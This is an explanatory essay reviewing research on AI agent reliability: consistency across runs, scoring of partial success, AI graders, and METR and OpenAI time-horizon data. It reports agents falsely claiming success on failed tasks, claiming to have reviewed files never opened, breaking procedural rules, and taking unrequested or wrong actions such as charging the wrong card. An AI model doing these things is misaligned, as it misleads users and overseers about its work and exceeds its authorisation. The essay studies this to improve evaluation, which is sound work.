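Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can count on greater capability to bring reliability only when agents are close to perfect accuracy. An agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, but they note that agents are far from this on realistic tasks. They expect this to last because researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Until then, developers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether an agent's failures are predictable enough to plan around.

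An agent's average success rate guarantees high reliability only when it is close to 100%. If runs of the same task are independent and the average success rate is a, then pass^k, the average chance of solving a task in all k runs, lies between a^k and a. It is lowest when every task is equally hard and highest when the agent either always or never solves each one. An average of 99% guarantees a pass^10 of at least 90%, but with an average of 60%, pass^10 could be anywhere from 0.6% to 60%.

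In some kinds of work, though, more capable models become much more consistent well before that point. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at tracing faults to their causes, with three runs per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases in some runs and not others, compared with 7% or 8% for Sol. Here the stronger model's main advantage was reliability, the reverse of the Princeton result on GAIA. So the objection is partly right, and how far it holds seems to depend on the task.

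### Why one run succeeds and the next fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied why agents that operate a computer through the screen are inconsistent. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. With GPT-5 and a scaffold called Agent S3, pass@10 was about 78% and pass^10 about 36%, so on roughly four tasks in ten the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They tested three explanations by changing one thing at a time and measuring pass^3.

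The first was randomness in execution. Three small open models ran at a temperature of zero, on a setup where the same input always gave the same output. (A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee this by itself, because tiny rounding differences depend on what else a server is processing.) Pass^3 rose from 13% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 21% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for the third. Making each model reuse one fixed plan did not reliably improve on ordinary runs either. An agent that always acts the same way can still fail when its surroundings change slightly. In a separate test, purely cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

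Ambiguous instructions mattered more. A request may have several reasonable readings, and an agent may choose a different one each time, but the scoring program accepts only one. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. They also had a simulated user respond to failed runs, with up to five retries. In one version the agent learned only that it had failed, and in the other the user explained what was wrong.

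The third explanation was that agents choose different plans on different runs, some more fragile than others. To test this, the team collected several runs, drew up a plan based on what had worked and failed, and gave the agent that plan for its next attempts. They then refined the plan once more. These trials used the clarified instructions.

| pass^3 on OSWorld | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
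| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clarified instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Retries after hearing only "failed" | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Retries after an explanation | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| Clarified instructions and a refined plan | 65% | 66% | 42% |

Plans from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, Kimi, but not Claude. The researchers suspect that this is because Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects their feedback system had trouble detecting from the screen. Explanations after a failure helped every model. However, these gains depended on information that an agent would not normally have. The clarified instructions drew on the scoring program, and both the retries and the refined plans required knowing which runs had failed. A real user would have to notice the mistake and explain it, which reduces the benefit of delegating.

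Repeated runs of a long office task can diverge at many points. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model's scores on one workplace software task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across three runs, although the software started in an identical state each time. The paper attributes the spread to small choices, such as which application to open first, how to read an unclear form field, and whether to retry a failed step or move on.

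### Coding agents are inconsistent too

These causes are not specific to office software, and coding agents also fail at tasks they have already solved. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A model's benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task was counted, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the model's text, and these small early differences grew into different solutions.

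Differences on individual tasks are much larger. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 change requests that experienced engineers had written for large, unfamiliar programs. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 47 of them at least once in five runs, but on only 9 in all five runs. For GPT-6 Astra, the counts were 36 and 15. Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that a user who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus 5.5, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would prefer Astra.

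Results on other coding tests vary widely. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores drop two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which has 17 tasks on simulating physical structures, GPT-5.6 Sol's score falls much less, from a pass@3 of 88% to a pass^3 of 72%.

| Work | Model | Runs (k) | At least one success | All successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
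| Simulation code | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 88% | 72% |
| Hard software changes | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36% | 15% |
| Hard software changes | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47% | 9% |
| Desktop software | GPT-5 | 10 | 78% | 36% |
| Business requests | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 94% | 18% |

This table can't be used to rank kinds of work, because the models, the tasks and the number of successes required all differ. Twenty successes in a row are harder to get than three. An agent's results also vary most on tasks near the edge of its ability, and Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for current models. Almost any agent would look erratic on a benchmark full of such tasks, whether they involved code or customer service.

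### Whether reliability falls faster in software

A better comparison would give the same models both kinds of work, at several lengths, with the same number of runs. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) did this in *Beyond pass@1*, using 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long they estimated a person would need, with 33 tasks of each kind at each length. Ten open models attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. They recorded whether each run succeeded outright and also gave partial credit for the three to six weighted parts of each task.

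With the standard scaffold, average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. Partial credit fell much further on software tasks than on the others.

| Average partial credit | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
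| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

This collapse is the opposite of what one would expect if coding agents were simply more dependable on long tasks, but most of it comes from the weaker models. On tasks longer than half an hour, the four strongest models (DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.5 Air) completed on average 78% of the software tasks, 72% of the web research and 90% of the document work. The other six completed 20%, 37% and 43%. GLM-4.5 Air was unusually poor at web research, while the other three strong models were about as good at web research as at software. All ten models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results for the strongest four are the better guide to current agents.

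The difference in length between software and document tasks was also greater for the agents than human times suggest. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas a software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25. At 99% accuracy per call, with no chance to recover from errors, an agent would complete 94% of 6-call tasks and 82% of 20-call tasks. An agent with the same accuracy per call on both kinds of task would therefore look more reliable on document tasks than on software tasks that take a person the same time. The scaffold also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens (pieces of text), which probably affected tasks with many calls the most.

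The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Its "reliability decay curves" plot average success, not the chance of succeeding every time, so they do not show whether consistency falls faster in software.

Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster with length than independent errors would predict. They treat a task in the 30-to-120-minute group as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks, so this method predicts that it would complete 33% of the long ones, and it completed 22%. But DeepSeek V3 completed 85%, more than the predicted 74%. The factor of four is also arbitrary, since the human times differ by much more than that. With a factor of ten, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would be 6%, well below the 22% it completed.

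The strongest models' results also vary more on long tasks than on short ones, which the researchers call a sign of capability. Most of this increase follows from the models' lower success rates on long tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and it is largest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded in 94% of runs on the two shorter groups of tasks and 83% on the two longer ones. These rates alone would make the variance 2.4 times as large, and the measured figure was 2.6. Weak models' results vary little on long tasks because they fail at nearly all of them.

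The paper's measure of "meltdowns", in which an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent, has a more serious problem. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, while most weaker models almost never did. But the detector responds to variety in the agent's last five tool calls, and in effect requires at least four different tools. It could therefore flag an agent that is working well as it lists a folder, reads a file, runs a test and writes a correction, but would miss one that is stuck repeating the same command.

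## Why partial success is hard to measure

Agents often leave a long task partly done, and testers have no agreed way to score the result. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks. Agent A completes six and fails the other four outright. Agent B does 60% of the work on every task and finishes none. If testers give partial credit for the share of each task done correctly, both agents average 60%, even though only A's owner has any usable results. If testers count only finished tasks, A still scores 60% but B scores zero.

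How much worse B is than A depends on how easily a person can take over its unfinished work. If each task takes a person an hour, redoing A's four failures takes four hours, and so does finishing the missing 40% of each of B's ten tasks. But B's owner must also work out where each task stopped, which adds two and a half hours at 15 minutes per task. A's owner avoids this extra work only if A reports which four tasks it failed. Otherwise, she has to inspect all ten results too.

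### Five ways to score a task

Testers have five main methods, which they often combine.

| Method | What earns credit | How it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing | A finished result | A near miss scores the same as no attempt |
| Checkpoints | Reaching set stages along the way | Early stages earn credit even if they lead nowhere, and a good route that skips a stage loses it |
| Weighted rubric | Meeting listed requirements, with more points for important ones | Points add up even when one failure ruins everything else |
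| Comparison of the final state | The right records or files at the end, by any route | Broken rules and unexamined side effects go unnoticed |
| Review of the whole record of actions | Sound conduct as well as a good result | Reviews are slow, and reviewers make mistakes |

The tests in most coding benchmarks are a form of final-state comparison because they check only the finished program, not how the agent wrote it.

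*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the testers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the agent gets a passing score if and only if it succeeded. Partial credit makes outcome validity harder to apply, because someone must first decide what a half-finished task is worth.

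### A missed payment and a missed message

Suppose a traveller asks her agent to find a flight, check it against her calendar, pay for it and tell her family when she will land. If the four steps count equally, an agent that skips the payment scores 75%, and so does one that skips the message. She can text her family from the airport, but if the agent hasn't paid, she may find out there that she has no seat.

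Partial success is hard to measure even when each step has a weight, because steps depend on one another. If a travel task awards 10 points for finding a flight, 20 for checking the calendar, 60 for paying and 10 for messaging the family, an agent that skips the calendar check, buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day and tells the family about it scores 80. An agent that finds a suitable flight, checks the calendar and then stops to ask which card to use scores 30, although it has taken only a minute of the user's time.

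A stricter rubric could give credit for the payment and the message only if the flight fits the calendar. The agent that bought the wrong ticket would then score 10, which puts the two in the right order. But an agent that did nothing would score lower, even though it would have saved her the fare. The scale has to go below zero to reflect that, for instance by subtracting the time and money needed to fix the mistake.

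*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists several mistakes of this kind that agents made in simulated airline bookings. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. In another run it bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment.

In their study of reliability, Rabanser and colleagues score harm separately. They rate the worst violation in each task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and compute

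safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

They leave this figure out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare disasters. The safety score has the same weakness to a lesser extent. An agent that commits one severe violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits four minor ones.

### Good results reached the wrong way

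An agent can break the rules and still leave the records correct, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls corrupt success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, reports that *Beyond Task Completion* found such violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, committed at least one procedural violation in 48 of its 58 perfect-scoring runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The rules covered steps such as asking for confirmation and checking the result of an action. Many of these lapses did no harm in the run where they occurred, but an agent that skips confirmations will eventually skip one that matters.

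Tests can also miss side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks that can lead an agent to cause them. In one, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock. The guest list includes outside partners, and the agent may send them new invitations that the user never requested. A program that checks only the meeting's new time would pass that run. Testers can check everything else the agent might have changed only in a simulation whose records they control, because nobody has a complete list of those things on the open web.

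Forty-five of the 201 tasks are ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two messages from Alice have that subject. The benchmark treats forwarding either one without asking as an unauthorised action. That is a sensible default, but some users would rather the agent send the newer message than ask which one they meant. The right score therefore depends on a preference the user never stated.

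Graders can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific code change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Checkpoints are more prone to this because they require particular steps as well as the right result. If the traveller mentions her Friday meeting in her request, an agent could choose a suitable flight without opening the calendar and still lose the credit for checking it.

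Reading the full log of a run can catch many of these problems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked at τ-bench conversations in which the simulated customer pushes for something the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 (the chance of succeeding in all five runs), but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

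Kirgis and colleagues answer two serious objections. The first is that "a win is a win", however the agent got there. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a shortcut that works in a test may not work in a real company. The second is that it is impractical for people to read millions of words of records, so testers will use AI models, which need checking themselves. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a record is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps. That is plausible for narrow questions, but AI graders do much worse when they have to judge whether a whole task succeeded.

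### Mistakes in the answer key

All of these methods assume that the testers know the right answer, but 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had faults such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Cuadron and colleagues found these faults in 2025. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 tasks, average success rose significantly across agents. Calibration also improved, because an agent that solves a task but gets marked wrong looks overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

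Kirgis and colleagues ran their own audit before they learned of the earlier one, and found errors in 25 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those two figures imply that pass^5 on the flawed tasks was about 1.6%. The average nearly doubled because half the test had been almost impossible to pass reliably. Some of the rise also came from the method, since the team began its search with tasks that agents almost never passed. But they checked each case by hand, and the earlier audit had found many of the same faults, so they probably didn't remove tasks just for being hard. A search that starts from failures will tend to miss the opposite error, where an agent passes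 without doing the job.

The original scores made these airline agents look about half as dependable as they were. But in software, the best-documented grading problem makes agents look better than they are.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

Programmers on a shared project usually submit a change for review, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR has twice compared these decisions with the results of automatic tests.

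In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged as is. Most lacked adequate tests of their own, and many had poor documentation or formatting. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and METR estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had averaged per task.

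Time to fix is an attractive measure of partial success because it shows how much work the user has left. It also includes the time needed to understand someone else's half-finished job, which a percentage leaves out. The 26-minute figure is very rough because it is based on four submissions and on guesses by people who had not written the original code.

In the second, much larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the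 automatic test scores, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Strict reviewers do not explain most of the difference. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and they rated the human-written ones about 90% of the way there on average. When METR counted any AI-written change rated above 80% as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. The tests also rarely rejected good work. In a small check of changes that had failed, maintainers would have accepted a solution for only one of 27 tasks.

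The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The study is good evidence that work can pass tests without being acceptable, but a poor guide to how often this happens with current agents.

Merged code can need more work too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would.

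### AI models as graders

Having maintainers grade an agent's work is expensive, so testers increasingly ask AI models to decide whether the work meets each requirement in a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as graders on 2,458 cases. Each case pairs an agent's work with one requirement and a human verdict on whether the work meets it. A grader's score is the average of its accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a grader that always answers yes gets 50%.

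| | Best AI grader | Human graders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research reports | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5% |
| Records of coding runs | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

The coding records were harder to grade because they were about seven times as long and many of the requirements covered how the agent behaved while working. Tests on the finished program can't show whether an agent obeyed a project's rules.

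AI graders tended to give credit for requirements that the agent had only partly met, and to apply conditions that were not in the rubric. Asking about four or five requirements at once saved money but made every model worse at grading coding runs, often by more than ten points. Taking a majority of three to five votes from the same model helped, although voting cannot remove an error that the model makes every time. The strongest graders shared about a fifth of their errors or less, so a panel of different models might catch more errors.

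AI graders also marked much like people in other studies. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software specifications, a single AI verdict matched a human reviewer's on 89.9% of criteria, while two human reviewers agreed on 89.6%. Human and AI graders gave identical marks on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), and the most common disagreement was an AI giving full marks for a half-met criterion. By contrast, AI graders were slightly stricter than a security expert in *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how agents respond to computer break-ins, but their marks had a correlation of 0.96 with the expert's.

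These results make AI graders look better than they should in one respect. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were too vague or impossible to verify, and vague requirements are common in office work and errands.

An error rate of 10% matters far more under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time, whether or not a requirement is met. If an agent really meets a share s of the requirements, its expected score is

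0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

Suppose a grader judges each item on a 20-item rubric correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. An agent that meets 60% of the items would score 58% on average, which is close enough for most purposes. But if a pass requires all 20 items, flawless work would pass only 12% of the time (0.9^20).

AI models are much less dependable at judging whether a whole task succeeded. Advani gave five models records of customer-service runs in which the agent had either succeeded or falsely claimed success. Each grader was scored on how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 50%. No combination of model and instructions scored above 65%, even when the grader could see the full task specification. Confident closing phrases misled the graders. A simple program that counted words and phrases reached 83% on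 tasks it had not seen. The graders included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

Agents that work through a screen can also fool AI graders. *OSReward* (2026) describes a drawing task in which the agent repeatedly failed to insert an image correctly but then saved the file successfully, which made a visibly wrong document look finished.

### False reports and the cost of checking

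A user who reads an agent's closing message is in much the same position as those graders. In Advani's customer-service data, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims, though the tasks also differed in other ways. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents using older models such as GPT-4o claimed success in 75.8% of the failures where they stated an outcome.

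Current coding agents do this as well. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents running on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, all small enough to fit in the model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent never saw the contents of at least one file. In 80.4% of these runs, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

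False claims are also common in everyday programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real sessions. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking.

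Finding an error can take as long as doing the job. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), people looked for the decisive mistake in failed runs that averaged 29 steps in customer service and 120 in software. They knew each run had failed, and they had the failed tests or database checks and three AI-written suggestions of where to look. The traveller has none of this help, so she would have to search for flights herself to find out whether her agent overlooked a better one.

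### What all-or-nothing scores miss

Counting only finished tasks would avoid these problems, but it would hide progress, because agents can improve a great deal before they finish anything. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and an agent's chance of meeting each one rises from 50% to 80%. Its average partial credit also rises from 50% to 80%, while its chance of meeting all ten rises from 0.1% to 11%. On a test of 20 such tasks, the weaker agent would almost certainly score zero, and the stronger one would finish about two on average. A further rise to 95% per requirement would take the completion rate to 60%. Someone who saw only completion rates would think the agent had suddenly become capable, when much of the improvement had come earlier.

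In METR's second study, for example, the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But many changes that would previously have failed the automatic tests now passed them, and maintainers objected only to the quality of the code. Someone who looked only at the merge rate would have seen almost no progress.

Partial credit is a less reliable guide to how much work remains, because agents may meet the easy requirements first and leave most of the difficulty for last. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) make this point in *We tried to automate Epoch* about office tasks on which the best agents met 65% of the requirements but produced nothing the organisation would have accepted without changes.

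## How coding agents perform on long software tasks

Coding agents look far more dependable in tests than at work. In METR's software tests, the best AI models of late 2026 can finish jobs that would take a person about a working week. Without human help, coding agents at OpenAI complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs that researchers give them.

### From an hour to a working week

In early 2025, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted that these models almost always succeeded on the shortest tasks but could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as the work of a remote assistant. So the gap between software tests and everyday office work was already visible.

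The horizon was doubling about every seven months at the time, and progress soon sped up. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, expected the record to reach 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Five weeks later, METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours.

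The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. Opus 4.6 was also near the limit of what the test can measure. When an agent solves most of the hardest tasks, its score can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

METR's set included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time, but only 4 (21%) reliably.

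Around the same time, agents wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), either of which would take one person weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than you would expect from agents with a 12-hour horizon. Cotra points out that these jobs were very well specified. Anyone writing a compiler for an established programming language can look up exactly what it has to do.

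Kinniment and colleagues updated the record on 20 November 2026 with METR's longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, whereas a seven-month doubling time makes it grow a little more than threefold. (METR also tried the models on work that calls for judgement, and they did worse there.)

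The new figures fit the older ones. Starting from 12 hours in February, a 3.6-month doubling time gives 40 hours in August. By September, GPT-6 Astra was running OpenAI's Dots. In January, Cotra had estimated only about a one-in-five chance that the record would pass 40 hours by the end of the year.

The working week is presumably Astra's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, since that is METR's usual headline figure. Its 80% horizon would be much shorter. It would be about eight hours if Astra's success rate falls with task length at the average slope for METR's original tasks, or about four hours if it falls as gradually as Opus 4.6's, because a more gradual decline means more failures on short tasks for the same 50% horizon.

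### How firm the test results are

The doubling time is better established than any single time horizon. METR treats the times it records for humans to complete tasks as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to account for small numbers of attempts, people who failed, and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

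The horizons moved much more. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time would barely change, because the error would stretch or shrink every model's horizon by the same proportion.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would be a bigger problem. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would be growing faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

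Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense because a task that half the people fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. METR's rough correction for overestimating the length of long tasks would lower the best agents' horizons by about 30%, so the two adjustments could largely cancel out.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting method mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. METR (2026) found that the penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. This would have made progress look a little faster than it was.

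Changing the tasks could also have disrupted the trend, but METR's previous change did not. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). This is only mildly reassuring because those intervals were wide.

### Real jobs at OpenAI

OpenAI has studied what happens when its own researchers give work to coding agents, and published its latest results in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

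Results also varied by kind of work. Coding agents did best at monitoring training runs, in which a model learns from data over days or weeks, and succeeded at 79% of these tasks. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes this second group as complex coding tasks.

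OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI classifier judged from the work whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The October figures presumably rest on a similar method.

Leaving out uncertain cases can shift the result in either direction. Suppose the outcome of 20 tasks in every 100 is unclear, and agents succeed at 46% of the other 80. That makes about 37 known successes, so the true rate could be anywhere between 37% and 57%. The remaining cases probably have results that are easy to check, such as a program that runs. If agents do worse on work that is hard to check, the published figures are too high.

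OpenAI's classifier can also make mistakes, as the AI graders did in Advani's tests. The classification is easier in OpenAI's case because the company counts only tasks where it could find out what happened, but it describes its measurements as preliminary.

Human help complicates the comparison with METR's tests, where agents work alone. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. A researcher who checks in occasionally therefore gets more finished work from an agent than the unaided success rate suggests, but the unaided rate is the relevant one for someone who wants to hand over a job without checking in.

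### A time horizon for real work

OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough estimate of a time horizon. The calculation below assigns every task the midpoint length of its group on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates.

| Unaided work at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
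| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon barely moved because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, flattening the curve of success rate against task length. Agents became able to complete many more long tasks but did not become much more reliable on short ones.

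The 80% figures are the weaker part of this estimate because they extend a curve based on tasks of two hours or more down to 15 minutes. But an independent comparison gives similar figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, reconstructed from general benchmark scores, with the companies' own data. That horizon is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so those estimates are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

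Google's data also come from inside the company, and Naam links them to the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026. The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Two companies with different models and ways of working have therefore reached roughly the same conclusion.

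### When the work itself changes

Researchers do not give agents the same set of tasks every month, so the overall success rate can rise or fall even if the agents stay the same. For example, agents might succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involve writing inference code. If a third of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are writing code, the average is 43%. If the proportions reverse and the success rate for each type of task stays the same, the average rises to 61%.

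OpenAI's September post shows that the mix of jobs given to agents changed. In January 2026, agents mostly produced research and infrastructure code. By August, they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. If those jobs are easier for agents, the shift raised the average. Researchers also learn what agents are good at, and may stop giving them the jobs they tend to fail.

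Other changes pushed the average down, as researchers began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks over the year. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human removes the effect of length, but it doesn't account for tasks that became harder without becoming longer. After a month of good results, for example, a researcher may trust an agent with a vaguer or more delicate three-hour job than before.

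A change in the mix of tasks probably does not explain most of the improvement. In the example with two kinds of work, monitoring would have to grow from 9% to 65% of tasks to double the average from 30% to 60%. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a change that large within a single group. METR's horizons also rose over the same months, on tasks METR chose itself. OpenAI could separate the two effects properly by rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with each new model.

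### Why the tests and the workplace disagree

A 50% horizon of 40 hours in METR's tests is about 18 times the 2 hours and 15 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. Some of this difference comes from how the two organizations measure the length of a task. Suppose the programmer who wrote some code could fix a bug in three hours, but someone METR hires who is new to the code needs two working days. METR would record a 16-hour task, while OpenAI's estimate might be closer to three hours if it assumes a researcher who knows the project.

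METR also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which often depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. For example, an OpenAI researcher may ask an agent to speed up a piece of software without mentioning that another team relies on one of its odd features. The agent could break that feature without knowing that anyone needed it, and a newly arrived contractor would make the same mistake.

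Some real requests may also be impossible, as when a researcher asks for an improvement that doesn't exist or a repair to the wrong part of a program. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 80%, and its 80% horizon would be a poor measure of its ability. This could explain part of the small gain in the 80% horizon at OpenAI, though nobody has published the share of such requests.

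METR's figure is more useful for judging how hard a problem agents can solve when the goal is clear, while OpenAI's data are a better guide to what happens when people delegate parts of their ordinary work. Tests that give general-purpose agents errands usually include some of the messiness of real life, so comparing METR's time horizon for coding agents with a success rate on errands would exaggerate the advantage of coding agents.

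### Changes that a maintainer would merge

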